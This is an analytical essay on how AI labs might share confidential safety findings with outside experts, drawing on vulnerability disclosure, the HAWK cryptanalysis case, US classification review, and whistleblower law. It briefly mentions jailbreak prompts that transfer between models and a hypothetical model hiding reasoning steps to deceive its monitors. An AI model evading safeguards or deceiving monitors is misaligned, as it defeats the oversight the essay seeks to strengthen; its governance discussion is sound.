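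The two teams counted different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues looked mostly at flaws that people had reported to vendors, in products that many researchers were searching at the same time. Ablon and Bogart looked at flaws kept for use in attacks by owners who had good reason to pick ones that others would miss. They also couldn't count a rediscovery if the second finder kept quiet. Their figure may therefore underestimate how many other people know about a flaw, while the figure from Herr and colleagues may be too high for obscure software.

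The RAND figure implies that outsiders would disclose about one of every 100 flaws kept secret for 90 days, while the Android figure implies that someone else would find 20. At the RAND rate, an embargo almost always protects users for the whole period. At the Android rate it still usually does, but one time in five somebody outside the embargo knows about the flaw, and that person may be an attacker.

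Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws. These models probably raise the rate, since many people can now search the same code with similar models. Secrecy would then be worth less than either study suggests, and long embargoes would be harder to justify.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

The first proposals to extend this system to AI concerned outsiders who find problems in released models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law and security. The paper proposes a standard report form, a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and rewards for reporting flaws. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected and set a delay before publication.

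The case for a coordinator is strong in AI because many flaws are "transferable". A prompt that gets one model to ignore its safeguards will often work on a competitor's model too. If a researcher tells only one company about such a flaw, the others remain exposed, and publishing it immediately exposes them all.

AI flaws are also harder to confirm than most software bugs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that a problem with a machine-learning model has to meet a statistical threshold, and that many problems, such as bias, fall outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. One transcript in which a model leaves out the reason for its answer proves very little. If the model does this on 60 of 100 similar problems, and an earlier version did it on five, the developer has reason to investigate.

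Channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents were still disorganised in 2026. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of them. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing options.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, produces one report that the user can send to several developers, coordinators and databases. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts would review the report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure to other affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report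 Flaws, So We Built One*).

FLARE-AI accepts reports about any AI system from anyone, so a lab employee could submit one, but that doesn't give the employee permission to describe an unreleased model.

### Anthropic and HAWK

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic became the finder when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, discovered a way to attack HAWK. HAWK was a method for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. In May, NIST, the US standards agency, had advanced it to the third round of a competition.

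HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in this lattice could work in roughly half as many dimensions, which makes finding the key far easier. Nobody had found such a symmetry. The attack in Straznickas and Weis (2026) finds one by searching for the shortest line between points in a second lattice, which anyone can build from the public key.

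This cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK-512, one of the two versions proposed for real use, from 2^150 basic operations to at most 2^108, which is still far too many for any computer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code needed an expected three hours and 42 minutes on one server to break a small version that the designers had offered as a target.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28, so the embargo lasted between four and eight weeks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company also asked academics to confirm its findings and gave advance copies to partners in government and industry. The designers helped check the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after publication, explaining that the obvious fixes, such as doubling the size of its parameters, would make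 it uncompetitive.

Others came close to the same result at about the same time. A preprint dated July 17, during the embargo, described a weaker attack that used a different method. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Hengyi Luo later identified himself as the preprint's author and said GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with little human guidance. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person also reached results similar to Anthropic's later in the week Anthropic published its paper. That person may have seen the paper by then. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. This case suggests that a longer embargo might not have held, though one example can't establish how often rediscovery happens.

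The embargo also had a downside for people outside it. On June 25, another group posted a paper suggesting a much more powerful attack on HAWK. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts trying to make it work before concluding that one of its assumptions was wrong. HAWK's designers may have known by then that a different attack would make their scheme unviable. Saarinen's work was still useful as a check on the paper, but other cryptographers may have chosen to study HAWK that month without knowing that its prospects had changed.

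No product used HAWK, so the embargo didn't protect any users. Its main benefit was that the people who knew the scheme best could look for mistakes before the announcement. Anthropic needed that help because the researcher who ran the project wasn't a specialist in lattices. Anthropic's other result that day, an improved attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher, shows how slow checking can be without a specialist. The model developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

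HAWK was therefore partly a consultation, in which a lab showed an unpublished result from one of its own models to outsiders who could judge it. This was easy to authorise because the company itself wanted their assessment and intended to publish.

Anthropic left open the harder question of what a lab should do if a model finds a serious weakness in a cipher that billions of people rely on. Vendors can't patch the mathematics, and replacing a cipher everywhere would take years. Disclosing the weakness after 90 days would expose everyone still using the cipher. Keeping it secret for years wouldn't work either if other labs' models could find it within weeks. Governments and the largest companies would probably have to start replacing the cipher before they could explain why, and attackers would notice, as outsiders noticed the odd changes to Linux in 2017.

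### Applying the rules to a lab employee

Normally, an outsider discloses a flaw to the product's owner. Someone who finds a browser flaw has usually found it independently and promised the vendor nothing, so they are entitled to set a deadline and publish. By contrast, an AI researcher who learns at work that their lab's model has stopped writing down its reasoning has promised to keep such information secret. If they told the lab they would publish unless it let them ask an academic within 90 days, they would be threatening to leak.

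A deadline can still help if the lab sets it for itself. The lab could promise to answer requests for outside advice within a few days, and pass any request still unanswered to someone more senior. Ninety days would be too long, because the training run would probably be over by then. A lab's own deadline is weaker than Project Zero's, since nothing becomes public if the lab misses it. But it would at least keep managers from ignoring requests indefinitely, and require a named person to decide on any refusal.

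AI labs can copy the practice of telling only a small group almost unchanged. The DNS and processor cases suggest choosing people who can help with the problem and leaving out those who would only find it interesting. The academic qualifies, and a student who runs the academic's experiments might too, if the lab approves and the student accepts the same terms, as on the Linux list. The duty to report an accidental disclosure at once is also worth copying, but people will only do so if they won't lose their job for an honest report.

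A neutral coordinator would be most useful when several labs have the same problem without knowing it. Suppose three labs each notice that a model's reasoning is getting sparser, and each suspects its own latest change to training. A coordinator that heard from all three could see that they had only one change in common, and tell each lab to test that one first, without naming the others. The labs would have to authorise this, and the coordinator would need staff who understand training. Holding secrets from three competitors would also make it an attractive target for thieves. FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC is a start, but CERT/CC's experience is mainly with software that is already in use.

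The right to publish doesn't carry over, and neither does the idea that a fix will end the need for secrecy, since rivals may still want the training method after the problem is fixed. A behaviour learned in training may also have no patch. The lab could go back to an earlier checkpoint and drop the length penalty, or try the extra training that worked for Anwar and colleagues, but the model might still omit the decisive step in 10% of answers, down from 60%. The lab would then have to judge whether that was good enough. As with HAWK, the only complete remedy may be not to release the system.

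An agreement with the academic therefore needs a different end date for each kind of information. Once the model is released, the agreement could let the academic disclose that the model's reasoning became sparse. Some evaluators' contracts already delay publication in a similar way. The reward formula could stay secret until the lab or someone else publishes it.

The rediscovery studies are also relevant to whether a researcher should consult an outside expert at all. The UK AI Security Institute has seen reasoning become harder to monitor in models from more than one developer. If rival labs are likely to notice the same effect within months, hiding it from one careful academic protects very little, and the lab would go without advice while its rivals worked out the answer. An unusual reward formula that no other lab is close to finding needs much more protection, and the researcher should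 try to get an answer without revealing it.

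## Expert review of classified work

Some government secrets, such as the design of a nuclear warhead, can't be published after 90 days or turned into a hypothetical question. Governments still need experts to look for mistakes in that work, and some of the best work outside government. The United States lets selected outsiders see these secrets and holds them to strict rules afterwards. An AI lab could copy parts of this system, though it lacks some of a government's powers.

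### Clearance, need to know and classification guides

Most American secrecy rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has judged them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information. The agency judges eligibility, usually called a clearance, after a background check. The last requirement, known as need to know, applies however high the clearance is, so a physicist cleared to study warheads can't browse reports from spies.

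Agencies are supposed to establish that a person needs access to classified information before they start a background check. This would be a good habit for AI labs too. The academic who might explain the thinning chain of thought doesn't need the release date or another team's plans. A lab that first works out what the expert needs to know may find that much less confidential information is at stake than it feared.

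Only officials with written authority can classify new information. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and they choose one of three levels (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) based on its severity. They also set a date or event that ends the classification, normally within ten years and at most 25, with a few exceptions. An employee without this authority who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide.

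Everyone else applies these decisions by consulting classification guides, which list an agency's secrets item by item. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies had more than 2,000 guides in use when President Obama signed the order. OpenAI's dismissed researchers seem to have wanted this kind of guide when they wrote that staff were guessing where the line was. An AI lab's guide would have separate entries for samples of reasoning and the reward formula, each stating who may see the material and when it stops being secret.

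Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Similarly, an anonymous question can identify a lab through three individually harmless details.

The order makes an exception for emergencies. If lives are in imminent danger, an agency head can authorise sharing classified information with people who have no clearance. The agency should share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and promptly inform whoever the information came from. AI labs could use a similar exception, because vetting an expert may take longer than the emergency lasts.

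### Technical review and prepublication review

In a technical review, specialists assess whether secret work is sound while there is still time to change it, and report to people who can act on what they find. Prepublication review is different: officials look for secrets in what someone who has seen them wants to say in public. For example, a retired intelligence officer submits a memoir, and officials tell the author what to cut. They can approve a manuscript that is entirely wrong, because they aren't checking whether it is accurate.

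AI labs do both prepublication reviews and technical reviews. A lab does a prepublication review when it checks a conference paper for trade secrets or redacts an evaluator's draft. A researcher who wants an outside expert's help with a puzzling training run needs a technical review. A lab can have a quick and fair process for approving papers but no process for showing an unpublished result to an academic. The people who approve papers may not be much help with technical reviews, since a lawyer can spot a reward formula in a draft without being able to tell whether the team needs outside advice.

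### The Drell panel

In spring 1990, the public learned that the American nuclear weapons laboratories wanted the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, taken off bombers waiting on runways because they feared a fire or crash could set off an accident. Congress asked three senior physicists for an independent review. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel, with Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The Secretary of Energy promised his department's full cooperation.

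The panel received formal briefings and visited a submarine base and a bomber base, but had no time to see the Army's weapons in the field. It put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section. The public part, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), still gave specific findings. It reported that computers had recently become fast enough to simulate a nuclear explosion in three dimensions, and that these simulations showed the older two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than experts had believed.

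The public part also let readers without a clearance check some of the reasoning. The official limit for a premature nuclear detonation was one in a million per accident. Modern warheads had a safety system with two switches, though only about half the stockpile had it. Tests suggested that each switch would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the switches fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Readers could see that the result depends on that assumption, and the panel warned that nobody could confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident.

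The panel described how much performance the new Trident II missile would lose if it were made safer. Switching the third stage to a propellant that was much harder to detonate would shorten the missile's range by less than 4%. Using a safer explosive in the warheads might mean carrying seven instead of eight. Congress didn't need to see the missile's design to debate whether the added safety was worth those losses.

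Secret review found the dangers but didn't get them fixed promptly. Experts had known how to make the nuclear stockpile safer since 1973, but the government didn't start modifying weapons until 1984. People with full access had been raising concerns about the SRAM-A missile since 1974, and it stayed on alert until June 1990, after the concerns became public. Publicity seems to have been the deciding factor, although the end of the Cold War had also made the missile easier to give up.

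The panel thought the existing safety committees were badly designed. Most members of two of them reported to the military service that would use the weapon. A one-star admiral chaired another, and some of its members outranked him, so pressing a safety concern could damage his career. The panel proposed "Red Teams" made up of people who had not helped develop the weapon under review. They would look for flaws in it and could take disputes as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe.

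The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved by 1995, partly because the military had retired older weapons. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had little reason to make the weapons programme look good.

### Reviews between Los Alamos and Livermore

The Drell panel wanted Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American warheads, to lead the reviews of each other's designs. The laboratories already knew each other's work well. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how they competed to design new warheads during the Cold War, when a nuclear test showed whether a design worked.

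Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, its weapons laboratories have had to rely much more on their own and each other's experts to find problems, according to the National Academies. These experts can examine designs, development plans and the engineering behind them. The National Academies' study found that peer review was working well but that competition wasn't, because designers had too few chances to practise the full range of design skills. People who have never designed a warhead are probably worse at finding flaws in one, so this lack of practice could also weaken peer review over time.

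The government agency that oversees the laboratories sponsored the study, so the study's praise for their reviews deserves some caution. An expert panel in 2007 was less satisfied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. nuclear arms policy for future is ill-defined, panel says*. The panel concluded that the laboratories could build and certify a proposed new warhead without a test, but it wanted more intensive technical reviews of the warhead's predicted reliability.

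Los Alamos and Livermore compete, but they can review each other's classified work because they work for the same government, which loses nothing if one learns the other's methods. AI labs can't easily do the same. If an OpenAI researcher shows a training method to a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI may lose its lead. The nearest equivalent for an AI lab is a second team inside the company that had no part in the training run. That team should use different methods where it can, because using the same ones risks repeating the same mistakes, as could easily have happened in the 1980s if a second laboratory had run the same two-dimensional models as the first.

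### SKIPJACK and the Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced a plan for encrypted telephones that police could still tap with legal authority. Each device would contain a chip, known as Clipper, running a secret cipher called SKIPJACK. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had designed the cipher. The devices would exchange a block of data containing an encrypted copy of the key to the conversation. Two custodians would each hold part of what police needed to decrypt that key, an arrangement known as key escrow.

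People had good reason to distrust a cipher they weren't allowed to examine, particularly one from an intelligence agency, so the government invited 11 outside experts to study it. They had to get a security clearance and could publish their conclusions but not the design, and six of them declined.

The other five published their findings, *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), on July 28, just over five weeks after their first meeting. They report that the cipher's designer explained every feature to them, and that the head of the NSA team that had tried to break it described those attempts. They also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, and the agency's staff helped write the programs.

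They first considered an attacker who simply tries every key. SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long, while those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, were 56 bits. The extra 24 bits gave SKIPJACK about 17 million (2^24) times as many keys. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, that advantage disappears after 24 halvings, or 36 years. So trying every SKIPJACK key would cost as much in 2029 as trying every DES key did in 1993.

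The reviewers also saw no significant risk that someone would find a quicker method. This was harder to establish, because a full evaluation would have taken years. They concentrated instead on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some checks of their own. If the NSA had overlooked a kind of attack, the reviewers could easily have overlooked it too. Their conclusion held, but only narrowly. The NSA declassified SKIPJACK in 1998, and cryptographers soon found an attack that worked on a version with 31 of its 32 steps, but not on the full cipher.

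The serious flaw was in another part of the system. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, volunteered to test a prototype card that used the same escrow scheme. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could keep the strong encryption while making the data meant for the police useless. Blaze found this without breaking SKIPJACK or seeing how it worked.

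NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its basic design objective of giving users secure communications that police could still tap with legal authority. AT&T pointed out that the card was for email and stored files, while Clipper phones worked in real time. The flaw Blaze found also left ordinary users' messages as private as before. But the government had chosen this complicated system to preserve police access, and the people most likely to take the trouble to evade it were those the police most wanted to listen to.

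The five reviewers answered their question correctly. They also warned that the security of the communications depended on the whole system, and they put off judging the escrow part because its designers hadn't finished it. Their public conclusions covered only the cipher, but a casual reader could easily have mistaken them for approval of Clipper.

AI labs could make the same mistake even when the expert is good and answers honestly. Suppose the academic studies the length penalty and concludes that it didn't make the reasoning sparse. The lab keeps the penalty, and later finds that its monitor misses misbehaviour even when the model writes everything down. Nobody had asked the academic about the monitor. A written answer should therefore list the parts of the system that the expert didn't examine, and the lab should include that list whenever it quotes the answer.

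The case also shows a limit of choosing reviewers in advance. The five reviewers had far better access than Blaze, but he could choose what to examine.

### Limits on secrecy, and how to challenge it

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they should leave the information unclassified.

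The order gives people with authorised access a way to invoke these bans. If they think a classification is wrong, they are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution and offer them a review by an impartial official or panel. If the agency keeps the classification, they can appeal to a panel with members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor.

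An analyst who thinks a report is classified only because it describes wasted money can argue this before people cleared to read it, without leaking it. The report stays classified in the meantime. Appeals go to a panel outside the agency but still within the executive branch, and an agency head who loses there can appeal to the President.

Presidents can replace such orders, and several have, but this one appears to still be in force. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) described it as the governing order in August 2025, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as current that December. In September 2026, Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also treated it as current.

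### Does the system keep too much secret?

Harper argues that the government classifies far too much. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify something. Staff applied existing decisions to new material 49 million times, or about 840 times for each original decision. One overcautious official can therefore create hundreds of unnecessary secrets. The oversight office stopped publishing these totals because agencies' data were poor.

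Classification guides often don't help. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of them in fiscal year 2024 and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. An AI lab that writes a guide should expect the same problem, because writing "confidential if sensitive" is much easier than listing what is sensitive.

Information can also stay secret after the reason for secrecy has passed. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that 17 interview transcripts from the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 remain classified, against the wishes of the inquiry. Officials can expect blame for releasing something harmful, but seldom for withholding something harmless. Managers at AI labs face similar incentives, and trade-secret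 law gives them another reason to be cautious.

Overclassification can hinder experts with clearances as well as the public. Members of the declassification board said in November 2025 that it slows the sharing of intelligence between people who need it, and each unnecessary secret adds to the material that an outside reviewer needs permission to see. The harm may still fall mainly on the public, since the order directs agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions, and the Drell panel seems to have got the access it needed.

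Harper proposes financial penalties for leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge classification decisions. Asking agencies to examine themselves may achieve less. A 2025 executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to look for overclassification in its own policies, and the commission (2025) recommended leaving all of them in place. The commission may have been right, but it had little incentive to find fault with its own policies.

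Agencies may also be able to keep information from the public without classifying it. In 2026, the Pentagon asked for power to exempt some unclassified records from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. A lab that limited what managers could mark "confidential" would have to watch for managers using labels like "internal" or "sensitive" to withhold information instead.

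### Slow reviews and friendly advisers

Former officials have long complained that prepublication review is slow and inconsistent. In Edgar v. Haines, five former government employees challenged the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence's office. They argued that the rules were too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021. The court was deciding whether the systems were constitutional, so its ruling is poor evidence about how well they work. Authors also can't use the order's procedure for challenging a classification, which excludes documents they must submit for prepublication review.

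Agencies can reasonably defend prepublication review because authors knowingly agreed to submit their manuscripts, and nobody can take back a secret once a book is on sale. But these reasons don't excuse delays, which better tools may help reduce. In May 2025, a research laboratory told the declassification board that it was testing AI models that might eventually assist with prepublication review. An AI lab could start with something simpler, such as a deadline for each review and a written reason for each cut.

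Ensuring that expert advisers are independent is harder. Among the SKIPJACK reviewers, David Maher of AT&T was working on a telephone that would use the chip, Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, and Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's secret ciphers. These connections helped the reviewers finish in five weeks, but also gave some of them reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

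The nuclear field is just as small. Foster had run Livermore before he joined the Drell panel, and he chaired another panel on the stockpile a decade later. Another former Livermore director chaired the 2007 panel. If a government insisted on reviewers with no ties to the weapons programme, few people who understood warheads would qualify.

Insiders can still be severe critics. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) reminded the Senate that their earlier reports had described a "disturbing gap" between the government's stated commitment to a safe stockpile and what it had done. The Drell panel was also blunt about the departments whose weapons it examined, probably in part because Congress had appointed it. This suggests that who appoints the reviewers matters more than whether they have worked in the field. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the public can't read the reports that stayed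 entirely secret, and those may have been gentler.

### What a private lab lacks

| | US government | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Clearances under common rules, with criminal penalties for some disclosures | Its own checks and contracts, which other labs needn't accept |
| Who can demand a review | Congress, as with the Drell panel | Usually the lab itself |
| Forbidden reasons for secrecy | Hiding lawbreaking or error, avoiding embarrassment, restraining competition | Whatever limits the lab accepts in its policies and contracts |
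| Appeals against secrecy | A panel from several agencies, then the President | Managers, or at most a committee of the board |

The gap in vetting is probably the easiest to narrow. Several labs could agree to accept one organisation's background checks, so that an academic wouldn't have to start again with each company. Each lab would still decide what the academic needed to know. Labs couldn't threaten academics with prison, but the risk of a lawsuit and a ruined reputation would deter most of them from leaking.

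The government has begun to examine AI models in secret. In June 2026, the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. Labs can volunteer some new models up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This could give labs access to experts who know things nobody outside government knows. It would do little for the researcher whose model's chain of thought is thinning, because that question isn't about cyberattacks and the researcher may not have clearance to read the answer. The secrecy has also led a watchdog group to sue for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

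The lack of a public mandate matters a great deal when a lab's managers would prefer not to find out what is wrong with a training run. Congress could send three physicists to ask about the Trident missile even if the Navy objected, but an academic can't insist on seeing an AI lab's logs. The lack of a mandate matters less for ordinary consultation, because the researcher and the lab both want to find the problem.

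AI labs also can't adopt the government's full list of forbidden reasons for secrecy. Trade secrets exist to give a company an advantage over its competitors, so a lab can't promise never to use secrecy for that. It could still promise not to use secrecy to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. As with redactions of evaluators' reports, one document can contain a trade secret and also reveal mistakes or embarrass the lab, so a manager who refuses to share it should have to write down which reason applies and whether the lab could remove the trade secret and share the rest.

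Someone then has to be able to check that reason, and a lab could arrange this fairly easily. It might appoint a few outsiders, under NDA, to hear appeals when it refuses an employee's request to consult an expert. They would need to see the request and the reason for refusing it, but not the model's weights. They would decide only whether one vetted person could see particular material, which is much less risky than deciding whether to publish it. The lab could keep the right to overrule them, as the President can overrule the government's panel, provided a named executive did so in writing.

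## What the law protects: reporting a danger and asking for advice

Labs must obey whistleblower laws, even if they choose not to let outsiders hear appeals. Several American and European laws protect employees who give confidential information to the authorities, but none of the main ones gives employees a general right to show a secret to an outside expert and ask what it means.

### The Right to Warn letter

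Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox published these terms, OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because those laws focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

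A California State Assembly analysis quoted the letter when it explained the aims of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the protections in the bill's successor, SB 53, to the concerns of staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SB 53 gave some employees protected routes to regulators and managers, but not to independent experts.

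### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people throughout the United States immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity, set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, also covers contractors and consultants.

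The researcher whose model has stopped writing down its reasoning could therefore show a lawyer the training logs to find out whether the lab had broken a safety law. The immunity wouldn't cover asking the same lawyer to help find the cause, because an engineering problem isn't a violation of law. It also covers only trade-secret claims. The provision doesn't mention dismissal or breach of contract, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files.

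A protected disclosure can reach an official "directly or indirectly". This wording might help a researcher who asks an academic to alert a regulator, but a court would have to accept that the academic was only passing on the information.

Employers' confidentiality agreements have to mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting violations. Otherwise, employers can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice.

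Sharing a secret outside the immunity isn't automatically a crime. The main criminal offence, which carries up to ten years in prison, applies only if the person intends to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and either intends to injure the owner or knows the disclosure will. A researcher who consults an academic to repair the lab's own model seems unlikely to meet those conditions. A civil claim doesn't require the same intent. It can depend on whether the owner gave express or implied consent, so an employee's job duties and their team's customs could matter in court.

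### California: SB 53 and the general law

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its whistleblower clause protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who runs the lab's monitoring probably qualifies, but an engineer who works on the reward formula may not, even if both notice the same problem.

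Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things, the first being that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

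Sparse reasoning alone falls well short of that. It would be much more serious if the model were leaving out steps to deceive the people monitoring it, but the researcher may need the academic's help to find out whether it is.

The other ground, that the lab has broken SB 53's own rules, is easier for a covered employee to establish. Those rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises to check that monitors still work before the lab uses a model widely, and the lab skips the check, the employee can report this without showing that anyone is in danger. A vaguer promise is less useful for such a report. Koch and his co-authors note that in September 2026, AI companies agreed with the White House to work with independent evaluators, a commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". Breaking a moral commitment doesn't in itself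 violate the law.

If a covered employee sues, they first have to show that a protected report probably contributed to their punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused in a report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the law overall but welcomed the internal channel and the duty to tell staff their rights.

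Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, protects other employees in California when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. But it doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's clause has no such exception, so whether an employee is "covered" could matter a great deal when the evidence is a training method.

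### New York: a safety law without a whistleblower clause

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows SB 53. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to a new state office but contains no protection for employees who do so. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed an earlier whistleblower section. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that existing labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

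Bores has a good case, because Section 740 of the Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers all employees, former employees and many independent contractors. They can report to a supervisor or a public body if they reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people, so a researcher who has found a serious problem outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe is better off under this older New York law than under California's SB 53.

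Employees in New York normally have to try to tell a supervisor about a danger and allow reasonable time to correct it before they report it to a public body. They can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and won't act. Public bodies include Congress and its members, but not universities or private evaluators.

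### The SEC's rule and the bill in Congress

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what American companies tell investors. Its Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, eCFR) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing an NDA to keep that person quiet, or threatening to enforce one, counts as impeding.

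This rule would help if a lab told investors that its monitors worked reliably when its own tests showed they didn't. If the lab hadn't misled investors, the rule wouldn't apply just because a model was dangerous. The rule also covers only communication with the SEC, so an employee can't use it to justify sending the tests to an academic who might explain them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would add protection specifically for AI workers. It has six sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Chuck Grassley, and MeriTalk reported plans for a companion bill in the House. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect workers who report AI security flaws or safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay.

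The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had backed the bill and argued that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs were discouraging disclosures. But as of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee on May 15, 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it by the end of the session in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

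### The EU directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. This protection took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission gained powers that day to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access the models for evaluation, and impose fines.

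The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report "reasonable suspicions" about actual or potential violations, either through an internal channel or directly to an authority. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but they don't lose protection for an honest mistake. They aren't liable for revealing a trade secret if they also had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the violation. If their employer then penalizes them, it has to prove that it had a proper reason. They can't sign away these rights in a contract.

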